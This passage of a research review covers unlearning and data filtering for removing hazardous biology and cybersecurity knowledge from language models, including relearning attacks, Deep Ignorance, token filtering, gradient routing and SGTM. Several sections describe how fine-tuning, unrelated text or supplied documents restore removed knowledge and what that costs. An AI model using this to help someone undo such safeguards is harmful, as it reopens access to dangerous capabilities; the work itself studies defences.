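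Some unlearning methods were more effective on knowledge added after pretraining. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and for false answers, close to the minimum set by guessing, but it was high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of invented facts, but the result fits the gap that other researchers found between fine-tuned and released models when they compared rare and popular facts. It is also a problem for much of the field, because many unlearning benchmarks use invented people who appear only in the fine-tuning data.

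The test is better at proving that knowledge is present than at proving that it is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and training on some of the facts would then leave the rest hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model hide some people's birthdays but still give other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays still rose from 35 to 83 per cent in the test, so the test can detect fairly fine-grained hiding. It also can't be used on a capability such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts, and this is a serious gap for dangerous knowledge.

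### Small distances and reversed paths

The simplest explanation for the return of unlearned knowledge is that unlearning barely moves the weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) tests this explanation on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Every unlearning method can therefore be compared with the ideal, a model that never saw that data. The forget set consists of atypical pictures, because a classifier recognises typical ones whether or not it trained on them.

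After unlearning with most methods, the classifier recognised about half of the forgotten pictures, as the retrained model did. The researchers then trained each classifier further without showing it any of those pictures. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retrained model stayed at around 50 per cent, so the knowledge must have come from what unlearning had left in the weights.

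The vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a short Euclidean distance. Siddiqui and colleagues also blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. For the vulnerable methods, the blends worked about as well as the two models they came from. Blends of the original and retrained models worked badly, which suggests that the retrained model had reached a different solution.

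The researchers then designed methods that move the weights further, for example by adding random noise to all of them and repairing the damage, or by adding a loss term that rewards distance. These methods resisted relearning much better but had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The researchers regard this trade-off as a basic tension that future work will have to reduce.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, were able to observe what happens inside a network when it relearns something it was made to forget. They trained two-layer networks to recognise whether a list of true and false values met any of several conditions, such as "values 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Researchers can tell from the weights of such networks which neurons detect which condition. The team then made the network stop recognising one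 condition while keeping the others. They did this by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector (the change in weights produced by extra training on the condition), and by distillation (training a student network to imitate the old one on everything except the condition).

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the pattern of weights for the erased condition. On a scale where 0 means an identical pattern and 1 an unrelated one, the average change was between 0.000 and 0.017. Training on the other conditions alone brought the erased one back in 46 per cent of trials after gradient ascent and 83 per cent after task vectors. After distillation, the same training never brought it back within the time allowed. The student's weights scored about 1 on the scale, but this proves little by itself, because a newly trained network would probably arrange its neurons differently anyway.

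To test whether the weights moved back towards their original values by chance, the researchers also measured how much of the movement during recovery lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. Random movement in four dimensions, the number needed for a condition with four values, would average about 0.42 on this measure, but the actual averages were between 0.91 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues think that an erased condition shares some of its features with the others, so training that improves the others also restores it. This is a new way in which entanglement makes it harder for developers to remove an ability while keeping the rest.

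Distillation resisted relearning best, but it requires training another network on the old one's outputs. For a large model, this would take much of the compute that unlearning is meant to save.

### Which weights and which directions

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can move a model a long way from its original weights by ruining it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that it matters more which weights move. They call a weight forget-critical if it is large and its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and retain-critical if the reverse is true. Their score for an unlearned model is

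FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D lists the squared change in every weight, and F and R list how forget-critical and retain-critical each weight is. The function cos is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap at all. A high score means that unlearning changed the weights the forgotten material uses and spared those that other material uses.

The score is based on the fact that training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of its input. If the input is inactive on some text, training on that text doesn't change the weight, so an edit to that weight survives. This protection weakens when someone trains the model on the forgotten material, which makes the input active again.

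Chen and colleagues therefore tested the score under that harder kind of relearning, on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models. The rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance. Without the models produced by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so distance predicted almost nothing among the standard methods. The score separates targeted methods from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones. All 30 models had unlearned facts about invented authors rather than knowledge from pretraining.

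Their defence sets the most forget-critical weights to zero. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent. After relearning from unrelated text, the pruned model scored 41.7 per cent, whereas a model unlearned with RMU rose from 47.9 to 55.2. Relearning did not restore what the pruning had removed, at least in this milder test. But pruning left more than half of the model's original advantage over guessing, and it lowered the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent.

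Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the explanation in activations. They split Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set into a few dominant components, which account for most of the variation, and many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90 per cent, but reversed changes to the minor components much less.

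They also derive this pattern from a simplified model of training, in which the share of a change that relearning undoes is roughly

1 − e^(−c σ² T).

Here σ² is how much the activations vary along the component, T is the amount of relearning, and c is a constant. If the activations vary 100 times as much along one component as along another, relearning that undoes 90 per cent of the change to the first undoes about 2 per cent of the change to the second. The dominant components represent what most passages on a subject have in common, so almost any passage on the subject helps to restore them. The derivation approximates training as linear and assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget set.

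These explanations fit together fairly well. An ordinary unlearning method makes a small change that is shared, so other training tends to undo it. But the explanations come from very different systems, and only Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on hazardous knowledge from pretraining with the kind of relearning test that Deeb and Roger designed.

### How far the defences have come

Early claims of lasting resistance did not hold up well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to preserve safeguards through thousands of fine-tuning steps. In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, the unlearning method was no more resistant with TAR than without it. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper itself reported a form of fine-tuning that defeats the method. They also tested RepNoise, another defence designed to resist fine-tuning,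 and found that the protected model recovered as much accuracy as an unprotected one.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, a narrow dip in the loss that a small change in the weights is enough to escape. Another defence is therefore to train the model so that unlearning survives even the most damaging small change. Xiao and colleagues found that this sometimes helped slightly, but inconsistently, and that it often somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

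*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a larger effect from a defence called BECON, tested on WMDP's biology questions in Zephyr-7B. After NPO alone, the model answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly. Its score rose to 51 per cent after one relearning test and to 63 per cent after a harder one, about what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With BECON added, the score after the harder test was 36 per cent. The model therefore still had roughly 28 per cent of its original advantage over guessing, compared with nearly all of it under NPO alone, which is a real improvement but well short of removal.

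Some recent methods come closer to matching a model that never trained on the forget set, on benchmarks where such a model is available for comparison. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates the weights, treating each weight matrix as a whole rather than as separate numbers. This reduced how much knowledge returned under every unlearning loss tested. With NPO and these updates, the model stayed close to the comparison model throughout relearning, while RMU with ordinary updates rebounded sharply. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining.

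*BLADE* (2026) shows that scores taken before relearning can mislead. On one test about invented authors, its method had the best balance of forgetting and retention of the eight compared, but it too did worse after the model relearned. The method in *De-attribute to Forget* was also tested on invented authors. Deeb and Roger found unlearning easiest under these conditions, so good results there may not carry over to biology that a model learned in pretraining.

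Xiao and colleagues obtained the strongest results on pretraining knowledge. They combined two existing losses, RMU and MLP Breaking, with two ways of steering unlearning away from the dominant components. MLP Breaking trains part of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to its original ones. To steer unlearning, their own method, MCU, removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget term, while an earlier method, CIR, removes them from each weight update. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's percentage scores on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU.

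| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
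| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The last row shows far less recovery than the 88 per cent found in 2024. After relearning, the model scored barely above guessing, and it had lost less than one point on the general exam. The same combination resisted relearning less completely on cybersecurity questions, where the score rose from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent, but it still did much better than RMU, where the score rose from 28.7 to 54.6. Adding MCU to the combination also reduced the rebound in two other open models of similar size, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

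With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement on biology came from CIR, and adding MCU lowered the final score by only another 3.3 points. Deeb and Roger estimated that their own scores were uncertain by up to about 5.5 points, so this difference could be chance. The evidence for MCU is better with RMU and on cybersecurity. With RMU, CIR alone lowered the biology score after relearning by only 2.2 points, and adding MCU lowered it by another 8.1. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered the score after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 37.6. But MCU seems to need CIR, because MCU alone lowered the biology score by little more than one point with either loss. RMU may also look worse here than it should, because Xiao and colleagues used retain text from the same subjects as the forget set, and Li and colleagues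 had found that general text works better with RMU.

These results show that the rebound Deeb and Roger found is not inevitable, but it is less clear whether they show removal. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as holding information specific to individual samples. A method that concentrates its changes there might hide each fact separately, which is the kind of hiding Deeb and Roger thought their test was most likely to miss. A score of 26.4 per cent would be expected whether the biology knowledge had been removed or each fact had been hidden separately. One way to tell the difference would be to test whether the unlearned model needs as much training to regain the knowledge as a similar model that never learned it needs to acquire it.

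## Models that never saw the material

Data filtering is the simplest way to make a model that never learned a subject. Researchers train two models in the same way, except that they leave text on the subject out of one model's training data. Any consistent difference between the models must then come from that text.

Training a model on filtered data is the closest thing to a direct test of the separability argument's third premise, that dangerous knowledge doesn't rest on ordinary skills and that a model can't rebuild it from them. If the premise is true, the filtered model should lack the knowledge and do everything else as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering also bears on the fourth premise, that the knowledge stays out, because a well-filtered model has very little hidden in its weights and so must learn, rather than recover, most of what it gains from further training.

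### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran this test on hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mixture with more high-quality and specialist text. The filtered models trained twice on a small part of their remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count.

The filter had two stages. A word search flagged every document containing at least two terms typical of the hazardous subjects, and a small classifier then selected which of those to discard. The "strong" version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search flagged, which came to 8.4 per cent of documents in the main part of training and 9.4 per cent in the final part. The "weak" version used the classifier in the final part only, where it discarded about 5 per cent of documents and replaced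 them with scientific text that the classifier had cleared. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

Both filters worked well on a repaired version of WMDP's biology questions. When the researchers measured how probable the model found each answer without showing it the other options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. With all four options in view, they still did worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, lowered the score further. Scores on general tests hardly changed, though EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the project, mentions a slight fall on the general exam MMLU under the strong filter in its companion post, *Deep Ignorance*.

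The score for ordinary biology came from MMLU's school and college questions. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP, but filtering is also most likely to do damage in those subjects. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how filtering affects knowledge of neighbouring sciences than its general scores suggest.

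The filtered models differed most from the others when the researchers trained them further. After up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, every model had improved, but the filtered ones still scored clearly below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking lost its effect after very little training. Training on unrelated text also undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This second result is better evidence than the first that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because unrelated text can uncover hidden knowledge but can hardly teach a model virology.

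Three hundred million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the tokens used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, was expensive to produce. The protection therefore works mainly against people who lack the data. Nobody knows how much effort it would take to collect truly hazardous text, or how well a model would learn from it.

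The first version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also describes an attempt to make the models' ignorance last longer by mixing deliberately false biology into the training text. This had little benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

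Filtering has also worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be abusive without precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering works best on the rare, factual material that the separability argument describes.

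### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can also get information from its prompt, for example when a search tool fetches a document. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models were close to guessing when they had to answer from memory (closed-book), but they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract (open-book).

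Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail the open-book questions too. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

This partly supports the third premise. The filtered models could read and use technical biology, so they had the skill to understand the material without having been trained on it. But this also means filtering removes only what a model would otherwise have remembered, and anyone who can supply the missing information can restore much of the lost capability.

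How much this matters depends on what the model adds. A non-expert could easily answer the questions with the abstract at hand, so they tested reading, not the ability to plan or carry out work. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can search for a document doesn't need a model to find it. But a model could still help a novice who can find a document and can't understand it, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

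The same result could be useful for a closed model. EleutherAI suggests that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate library and give only trusted users access to it.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deep Ignorance discarded whole documents. A news article about farming may contain one paragraph on an infectious disease, so a document filter must either discard the farming material or keep the disease material. Even small fragments can matter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, although its developers had tried to train it only on English.

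Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing individual tokens from the training data. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology and everything else. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a meaningless placeholder and didn't train the model to predict the original token.

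The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In a comparison at 521 million weights, removing individual tokens from the training data reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C has a loss of ℓ on medical text. Let C₀(ℓ) be the compute that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. Then

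slowdown = C / C₀(ℓ).

For example, suppose ordinary models reach a loss on medical text of 4.0 nats with 1 unit of compute, 3.5 with 10, 3.0 with 100 and 2.5 with 1,000. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.5, it predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000/10, or 100.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model the researchers trained. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The researchers also acknowledge that loss makes token removal look more effective than it is, because loss measures how well the model predicts the kind of tokens it was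 never trained to predict.

Their other tests show a smaller difference between the methods. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance. When the models had to write answers to common health questions, the token-filtered ones were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed the answers less. Scores in subjects far from medicine didn't fall, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

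Models trained with medical tokens removed can still learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, they declined these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they seldom declined ordinary ones. The document-filtered model had trouble telling the two apart. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text without understanding it. But the filtered models were much worse at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer probably couldn't teach them to treat different forbidden subjects differently.

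### What happens as models grow

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers filtered out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The difference between filtered and ordinary models widened with size on the filtered subjects and stayed small on the others.

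Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio, which is the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.25 means that the filtered model has reached the loss an ordinary model had a quarter of the way through training. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's, because they measure progress within one training run and not across models of different sizes. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, a small model that had never seen stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on them. Much of predicting such a story depends on knowing ordinary English, which the model had learned from other stories.

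To explain the trend, Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning how sentences and scientific papers work, which it can learn from any subject. A large model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement would come from facts about viruses, which a filtered model misses.

This is encouraging for the third premise, because sceptics predict that more capable models will be better at working out what is missing. But Roland and colleagues measured loss, in models far smaller than the leading ones, and trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that filtering misses, or from examples in a prompt.

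In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Scientists use these models to predict how proteins behave. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left most of their performance on other proteins intact.

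The researchers measured how much a model can learn about the excluded material from everything else. On one prediction task, they compared how much filtered and unfiltered models improved between the smallest size and the largest. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99 per cent on other proteins. The 36 per cent figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent. The results suggest that most of the improvement on viral proteins depended on seeing the excluded material, but that a fair part carried over from the rest.

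But when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing material, nearly all of the lost performance came back, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. They also estimate that undoing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100, given suitable data, although the models in that study had not caught up by the end of the longest training run. The estimate for protein models leaves out the cost of finding data because most of it is already public, but that cost could be much larger for hazardous text.

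These figures limit what can be concluded from the fourth premise. A well-filtered model meets the definition of removal, since it has to learn the material from scratch. But it still has the general skills that make learning quick, so it may need very little training to learn a narrow subject. Quick relearning therefore doesn't prove that an unlearning method only hid the knowledge.

### Why two studies disagree about relearning

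Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less relearning, as a share of pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size. Much of the disagreement may come from the studies using different denominators to calculate that share.

Suppose a small model needs 10 million tokens to catch up and a model ten times as large needs 40 million. If both trained on 10 billion tokens, the catch-up tokens rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the training total. If the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens instead, the share falls from 0.1 to 0.04 per cent, although the larger model still needs 40 million tokens to catch up.

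Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more tokens, as developers usually do to get the best result from a given amount of compute. The studies also differ in subject and in kind of model, so the token budgets may not be the only reason their results differ. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved faster with each step of relearning, but these models also had more to regain, and this outweighed their faster improvement.

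The share of pretraining shows how much compute relearning takes relative to the model's original training. An attacker, however, cares about the total compute, which rose with model size in the protein study. Maiwald and colleagues think this total could become a serious obstacle to relearning in much larger models, but they are extrapolating from models of at most 3 billion weights.

### Labelling errors and over-removal

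Filtering depends on identifying the hazardous text. Because that text is rare, even an accurate filter can remove far more harmless text than hazardous text. Suppose that one billion tokens in a trillion are hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It removes 950 million hazardous tokens and about 10 billion harmless ones, and misses 50 million hazardous tokens. A stricter setting would catch more of the hazardous tokens but also remove more harmless text.

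Small classification errors can make filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When they deliberately flipped some of its labels, the slowdown shrank sharply with the first few extra errors and more gradually after that. Setting a poor classifier to remove much more text restored much of the effect, but made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can make up for this, because they can learn ordinary subjects from the remaining text.

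Missing labels cause a similar problem. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data and treated the rest as ordinary text. The filtered models' compute ratio on the subjects they were supposed to lack was then 0.85, so they had learned nearly as much as an unfiltered model. (A routing method did better, at 0.60.)

It is also hard to know beforehand which classifier will make the best filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested several classifiers on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on artificial examples. But when the team used it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, the score on hazardous questions of a model trained on the filtered data rose slightly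 instead of falling. The artificial examples probably didn't resemble real training text closely enough.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Anthropic's researchers call this a 33 per cent reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. But even the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, and the filtered one kept two thirds of that advantage. The researchers did not test whether further training would undo the effect.

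In the Anthropic study, stricter filtering mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. But EleutherAI's filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents with little effect on most tests, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is usually a bigger problem than filtering too much. I expect standard tests to miss some of the damage, though, since they contain few questions on rare subjects. The EleutherAI team acknowledges that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

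Sceptics expect the trade-off to be much worse for leading models, and the published comparisons don't show whether they are right. The largest used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers stopped training the unfiltered version once it answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so if they discover a new hazard afterwards, they must either retrain the model from scratch or use unlearning.

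### Separable text and separable weights

At the model sizes tested so far, filtering results support a limited version of the third premise fairly well. Models can learn general skills and much of ordinary biology without the excluded text, and they can't rebuild most of the missing facts from what remains. In that sense the knowledge is separable in the data. The separation is incomplete, because filtered models also lose some knowledge of neighbouring sciences, and what they still learn from those sciences gives them some ability in the excluded subject.

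The evidence is weaker for capabilities that combine common facts. A filter looks for text about dangerous subjects, but Rathi and Radford point out that a model may gain a dangerous ability from other text. If every document is harmless by itself, there is no reason to filter any of them out. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

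Hazardous knowledge may be separable in the training data but not in the weights of a model that has already trained on all of it. For example, a model with a single weight, w, might have a loss of (w − 4)² on ordinary text and (w − 2)² on hazardous text. If it trains equally on both, it settles at w = 3, where the total loss is lowest. Leaving out the hazardous text gives w = 4, which is ideal for ordinary text, so filtering works perfectly. But no part of the 3 is specific to the hazardous text. Deleting the weight by setting it to zero raises the loss on ordinary text from 1 to 16. The only way to get from 3 to 4 is to train the model again.

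A real network has billions of weights and more room to store different knowledge separately, but filtering the training data can't show whether it does. The filtered model is a different network, whose weights were never fitted to the excluded text. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments with blended image classifiers suggest the same conclusion.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning directly. They used RMU to unlearn medicine from ordinary models, then measured how much further training it took to bring medicine back. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to learn medicine as the unlearned model did. The model trained with document filtering needed only about 1.5 times as many, perhaps because more medical text had slipped through. RMU is an old method, and newer ones resist relearning better. Still, a filter could separate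 out most of the medical material in the training text, and RMU could not make the same separation in the weights.

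## Models built so that a part can be removed

A developer could keep hazardous text in the training data and decide in advance where in the network the knowledge from it will go. The model would learn from that text mainly in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. The separability argument's second premise is that rarely used knowledge has its own place in the weights. Developers could make this true of models trained this way, whether or not it holds for ordinary models.

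*Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues for this approach on the strong claim that ordinary training inevitably entangles memorised text with general abilities, which fundamentally limits unlearning in a finished model. LACUNA and the experiment on entangled biology articles both trained models with a removable part to study other unlearning methods, but this kind of training was invented to remove knowledge.

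### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form,

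change in a weight = −η × m × gradient,

where η sets the size of the step, and m is 1 if this text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. Every weight can still take part in predicting the text. The mask only controls which weights learn from it.

They first tried this on a small network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. Using the second half alone, another network could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving pictures out of the training data would not have had this effect, since a network trained on only one group of digits still encoded the other group well enough to reconstruct it. Routing, together with a penalty that discouraged large encodings, separated two groups of digits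 that a network would normally represent with shared features.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some of the layers, routed chosen text to those neurons throughout training, and then deleted them. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair the damage. In a model with 28 million weights, they tried to remove what the model had learned from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the training data.

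When every such story had a label, a filtered model was harder to retrain on the excluded stories than a routed one, and after a correction for the damage to the model's general performance, routing resisted retraining no better than RMU. But when some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

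The researchers then trained a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 nats on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. After some repair on general text and a brief relearning test, the loss on the biology text was still 0.18 nats higher than before the deletion, but the loss on general text was only 0.03 nats higher. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the neurons had evidently come to hold more about the subject than those 20 words. The model was still far from ignorant of the subject, though, because a rise of 0.18 nats means only about 17 per cent less probability for each true token.

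### Absorption

Routing some of the text also changes what a model learns from the rest, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled text first creates features in the designated part of the network, and these features then help predict related unlabelled text. Because they reduce the model's errors on that text, training has less to correct, and the other weights learn less from it.

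A model with two weights, a and v, shows how removal could work. Suppose its loss on hazardous text is (a + v − 1)², both weights start at zero, and the developer plans to delete v after training. The loss starts at 1. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and stops at a = v = 0.5, where the loss is zero. Deleting v then raises the loss only to 0.25, because a still holds half of what the model learned. If every hazardous passage is labeled and training on those passages changes only v, training stops at v = 1 and a = 0, and deleting v returns the loss to its starting value of 1.

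Now suppose that half the passages have no label and may change both weights. Since v learns from all the passages and a learns from only half, v moves twice as fast, and training stops at v = 2/3 and a = 1/3. Deleting v raises the loss to about 0.44. A filter that discards the labelled half does much worse, because the model still trains on the unlabelled half until its loss is zero. In this example, v absorbs some of what the model would otherwise store in a.

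Cloud and colleagues found an early sign of a similar effect in a real network. They trained a model with 303 million weights in which the word "California" could affect only one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California".

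### SGTM

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, which reserves a small share of each layer for the knowledge to be removed. In the main experiments, this share was one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of its several thousand neurons. The developer sorts the training text into three groups, and SGTM treats each differently.

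| Text | Reserved part while predicting | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | On | Learn | Frozen |
| Labelled as ordinary | Off | Unchanged | Learn |
| Unlabelled | On | Learn | Learn |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved part for some of the ordinary text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

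The 2024 version applied its masks to the signals that training sends backwards through the network. This disturbed learning in weights the researchers had not meant to affect, and also let some weights outside the designated part learn from the routed text. SGTM lets the signals pass normally and applies its masks only to the final weight changes.

Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. When they deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, the filtered model quickly learned the language from them, while the SGTM model learned much less. To measure the difference, the researchers worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to predict Spanish equally well. In one case, an SGTM model had read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but, after the deletion, knew only as much as an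 ordinary model that had read 965,000. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007,

whereas for a filtered model it is 1 by definition. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. In a model trained with complete labels, they measured which weights new Spanish text would change most if nothing were masked. Relative to their size, the reserved weights had much larger gradients than the others. This supports the explanation, but the other weights had gradients almost as large on Spanish text as on English text. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they did not measure direction.

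### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The target was biology articles, as labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

The table shows the compute penalty for each method, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well, as a percentage of the compute the method used. A 95 per cent penalty equals a 20-fold slowdown.

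| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Other subjects | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The filters have negative penalties on other subjects because the filtered models used the time they saved to train on those subjects. SGTM's penalty on them is 5 per cent in the detailed results, though Shilov and colleagues also give it as 6 per cent. Either penalty would be expensive for a leading model.

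Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off because, at any given level of performance on other text, it left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Their results support this, but the effect on neighbouring sciences deserves more attention. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM raised the penalty on biology from 95 to 99 per cent and the penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science from 7 to 38 per cent. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because articles on medicine contain biology, but a developer who wanted a useful medical assistant might still prefer the weak filter.

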